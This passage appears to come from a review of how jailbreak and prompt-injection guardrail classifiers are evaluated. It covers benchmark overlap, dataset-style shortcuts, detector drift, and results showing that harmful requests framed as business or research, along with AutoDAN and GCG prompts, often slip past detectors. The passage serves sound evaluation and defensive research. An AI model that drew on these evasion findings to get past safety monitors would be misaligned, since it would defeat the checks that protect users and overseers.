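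Overlap between training and test data probably also inflated the classifiers' scores on the first group. Zizzo and colleagues removed duplicates within and between datasets, but three of their datasets started from the same AdvBench requests. One contains the plain requests, and the other two contain versions altered by automated attacks. Removing exact duplicates would leave all three versions of a request in place. They trained on about 64% of the first group, so if they split each dataset at random, a request in the test portion had about an 87% chance (1 − 0.36²) of appearing in the training data in at least one other version.

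The second group isn't wholly new either, since the training data included the forum collection by Shen and colleagues, who took some of their prompts from JailbreakChat. The classifiers' performance might have dropped further on material with no such overlap. Zizzo and colleagues conclude that either public datasets already cover the variety of jailbreaks, and a classifier that needs little compute is good enough, or larger guardrails handle new attacks better but no public dataset is rich enough to show it.

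### Learning the dataset instead of the harm

A guardrail can also score too well without having seen any of the test prompts, by learning what each dataset looks like. Fomin (2026) investigated this in *When Benchmarks Lie*, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. The datasets included harmful requests, jailbreak prompts, attempts to extract a password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model has to process, such as an email. The detector was a simple classifier that took the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B as input.

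Fomin first tested the classifier in the usual way, by training it on part of every dataset and testing it on the rest. Fomin then held out one whole dataset at a time and trained the classifier on all the others. AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen malicious prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, fell from 0.996 in the first test to 0.912 in the second. This means the classifier ranked 88 of every 1,000 such pairs wrongly, up from four. With three other language models, AUC fell by between 0.08 and 0.165.

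Fomin found no malicious prompts that occurred in more than one dataset, so copied requests can't explain this gap. The likelier explanation is that each dataset has a recognisable style. A second classifier correctly identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. Six datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so a detector that recognised one of those eleven could label the prompt correctly from that alone. However, five datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts still showed an average gap of 12.5 points.

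Fomin doesn't claim to have proved the cause. Removing 14 internal features that seemed to depend on particular datasets barely changed the result, perhaps because the detector could use other features instead. Seven standard techniques for making classifiers less dependent on their training sources also failed to close the gap.

When each dataset was held out in turn, Fomin's detector found 90.8% of AdvBench requests but only 42.8% of HarmBench requests. Extracting the activations differently raised these figures to 97.7% and 65.0%, which left a gap of 33 points. This gap fits the view that AdvBench requests are unusually overt. But Fomin used 400 HarmBench requests, which is the number of text requests in the full set, so the sample was probably that whole set, half of which is copyright requests or requests with background text. AdvBench has nothing like these, and a hand-written set without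 them might have been much easier to detect.

### Memorisation or a different kind of prompt?

Some guardrails do very badly on new datasets, probably because they have memorised public examples. *GuardNet* (2026), a paper on detecting jailbreaks and prompt injections, reports that ProtectAI v2 had a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on a test set that overlapped with public data. It then scored 0.000 on *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), which pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same topics. The paper treats this contrast as evidence of memorisation.

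Fomin's tests of the same guardrail, ProtectAI v2, suggest another reason. The guardrail detected 74% of jailbreak prompts and every attempt to extract a password, but none of the plain harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. It is built to detect prompt injections, and a plain harmful request doesn't contain one. JailbreakBench also consists of plain requests, so we would expect the guardrail to score near zero there even if it had memorised nothing. It may still have memorised the first test set, but a test on a different kind of text can't show that.

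In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) compared guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. The new prompts mostly present a harmful request as ordinary business or research, so they are much less overt than most public prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best guardrail on the public prompts, classified 91.0% of them correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suspects that public test prompts had leaked into the guardrails' training data, but acknowledges that differences in style could also explain the drop.

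Some of the gaps are exaggerated because the public and new sets contain different shares of harmless prompts. Young's totals imply that 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guardrail that let everything through would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, an apparent loss of more than 30 points.

| Guardrail | Correct, public prompts | Correct, new prompts | Harmful prompts found, public | Harmful prompts found, new |
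|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29% to 36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21% to 22% | 19% to 27% |

The last two columns are estimates from the published totals, given as ranges because the results for the ten harmless new prompts aren't reported separately. Qwen3Guard's loss is real and very large. Almost all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's apparent 26-point loss comes from having fewer harmless prompts to get right, since it was about equally bad at finding harmful prompts in both sets.

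Young also wrote the new prompts and chose approaches that seemed likely to work. The results show that Qwen3Guard has a serious weakness, but a company can't use them to predict how often its own guardrail will fail, because real attackers won't use the same mix of approaches.

### Later months and new kinds of attack

Even a detector trained on the right kind of prompt can go out of date. Piet and colleagues trained one on the first month of their ten-month collection of jailbreaks and ordinary prompts, then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

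Retraining the detector each week solved most of the problem. The researchers let the detector label the new prompts itself, then trained it on those labels. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary prompts, the retrained detector missed 0.3% of the jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 4.2% for the unchanged one. Training it on human labels did no better. This method works only when jailbreaks change slowly, because a detector can't correctly label an attack that it doesn't recognise.

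The slow change may be partly due to how the researchers built the collection. A "new" jailbreak in the ninth month could be one of the same 76 JailbreakChat texts with a different harmful request attached. The harmless prompts also came from a separate source, WildChat, so the detector could have succeeded partly by telling the sources apart, as in Fomin's study. Both would make the detector look better than it would on a company's own traffic.

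Changing the kind of attack affected the result much more than the passage of time did. Piet and colleagues tested their retrained detector on prompts from AutoDAN and GCG, two automated methods that were missing from the collection. Of the prompts that got harmful answers, it detected 10% of those made with AutoDAN and 14% of those made with GCG. The 2,800 prompts were less varied than their number suggests, because the researchers made them by combining only 32 AutoDAN texts and 24 GCG texts with the same 50 harmful requests.

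They also built a monitor that depends little on how a jailbreak is worded. It attaches ten other harmful requests to a suspected jailbreak and checks whether a small model answers them. The monitor caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the successful GCG prompts. On the main collection it did worse than the retrained detector, but its performance didn't decline over the ten months. A defence that tests what a prompt does is less affected by the quirks of a dataset, though it takes far more compute to run.

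### Benchmarks with common ancestors

Benchmarks often share requests, so good results on several of them may be less reassuring than they seem. Of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues took 18 from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench or its predecessor, the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, and wrote the other 55. They criticise many earlier datasets for duplicates and impossible requests, and made sure that each request in their own set was distinct and that a model could fulfil it in text. Careful selection removes such faults, but the 45 inherited requests still overlap with the earlier sources.

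Progress can look broader than it is when a benchmark reuses requests from older ones. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds on 20% of both the reused and the new requests in JailbreakBench. The developer then trains the model on AdvBench and HarmBench until it refuses all 45 reused requests, with no effect on the other 55. The jailbreak's success rate on JailbreakBench falls from 20% to 11%. Scores on the two older benchmarks improve too, and a reader might mistake the three improvements for independent evidence of progress.

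Reusing prompts across datasets also makes it harder to claim that a test is new to the systems being tested. *GuardNet* describes the JailbreakBench prompts as previously unseen by every classifier in its comparison. But 18 of the JailbreakBench requests came from AdvBench, so any developer who trained on AdvBench may have used some of them, even if they never used JailbreakBench.

Removing shared requests only partly separates one dataset from another. Before testing StrongREJECT, Golchin and Wetter removed the 25 requests that came from AdvBench. The two sets still gave nearly identical results, at 3.54% and 3.86% in the original wording and 88.06% and 87.54% after rewording, so copied requests can't explain the agreement. The models may respond consistently to both sets, or StrongREJECT may have kept AdvBench's blunt style even where it changed the subject. Mazeika and colleagues modelled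 some of HarmBench's requests on AdvBench without copying them, and a search for duplicates wouldn't detect this.

Chao and colleagues recorded the source of every request in JailbreakBench, so anyone reporting a result can give separate success rates for the 45 copied requests and the 55 original ones. With so few requests in each group, the margin of error is about 13 to 15 percentage points either way when the rate is near 50%, so only a large difference between the two rates would be convincing.
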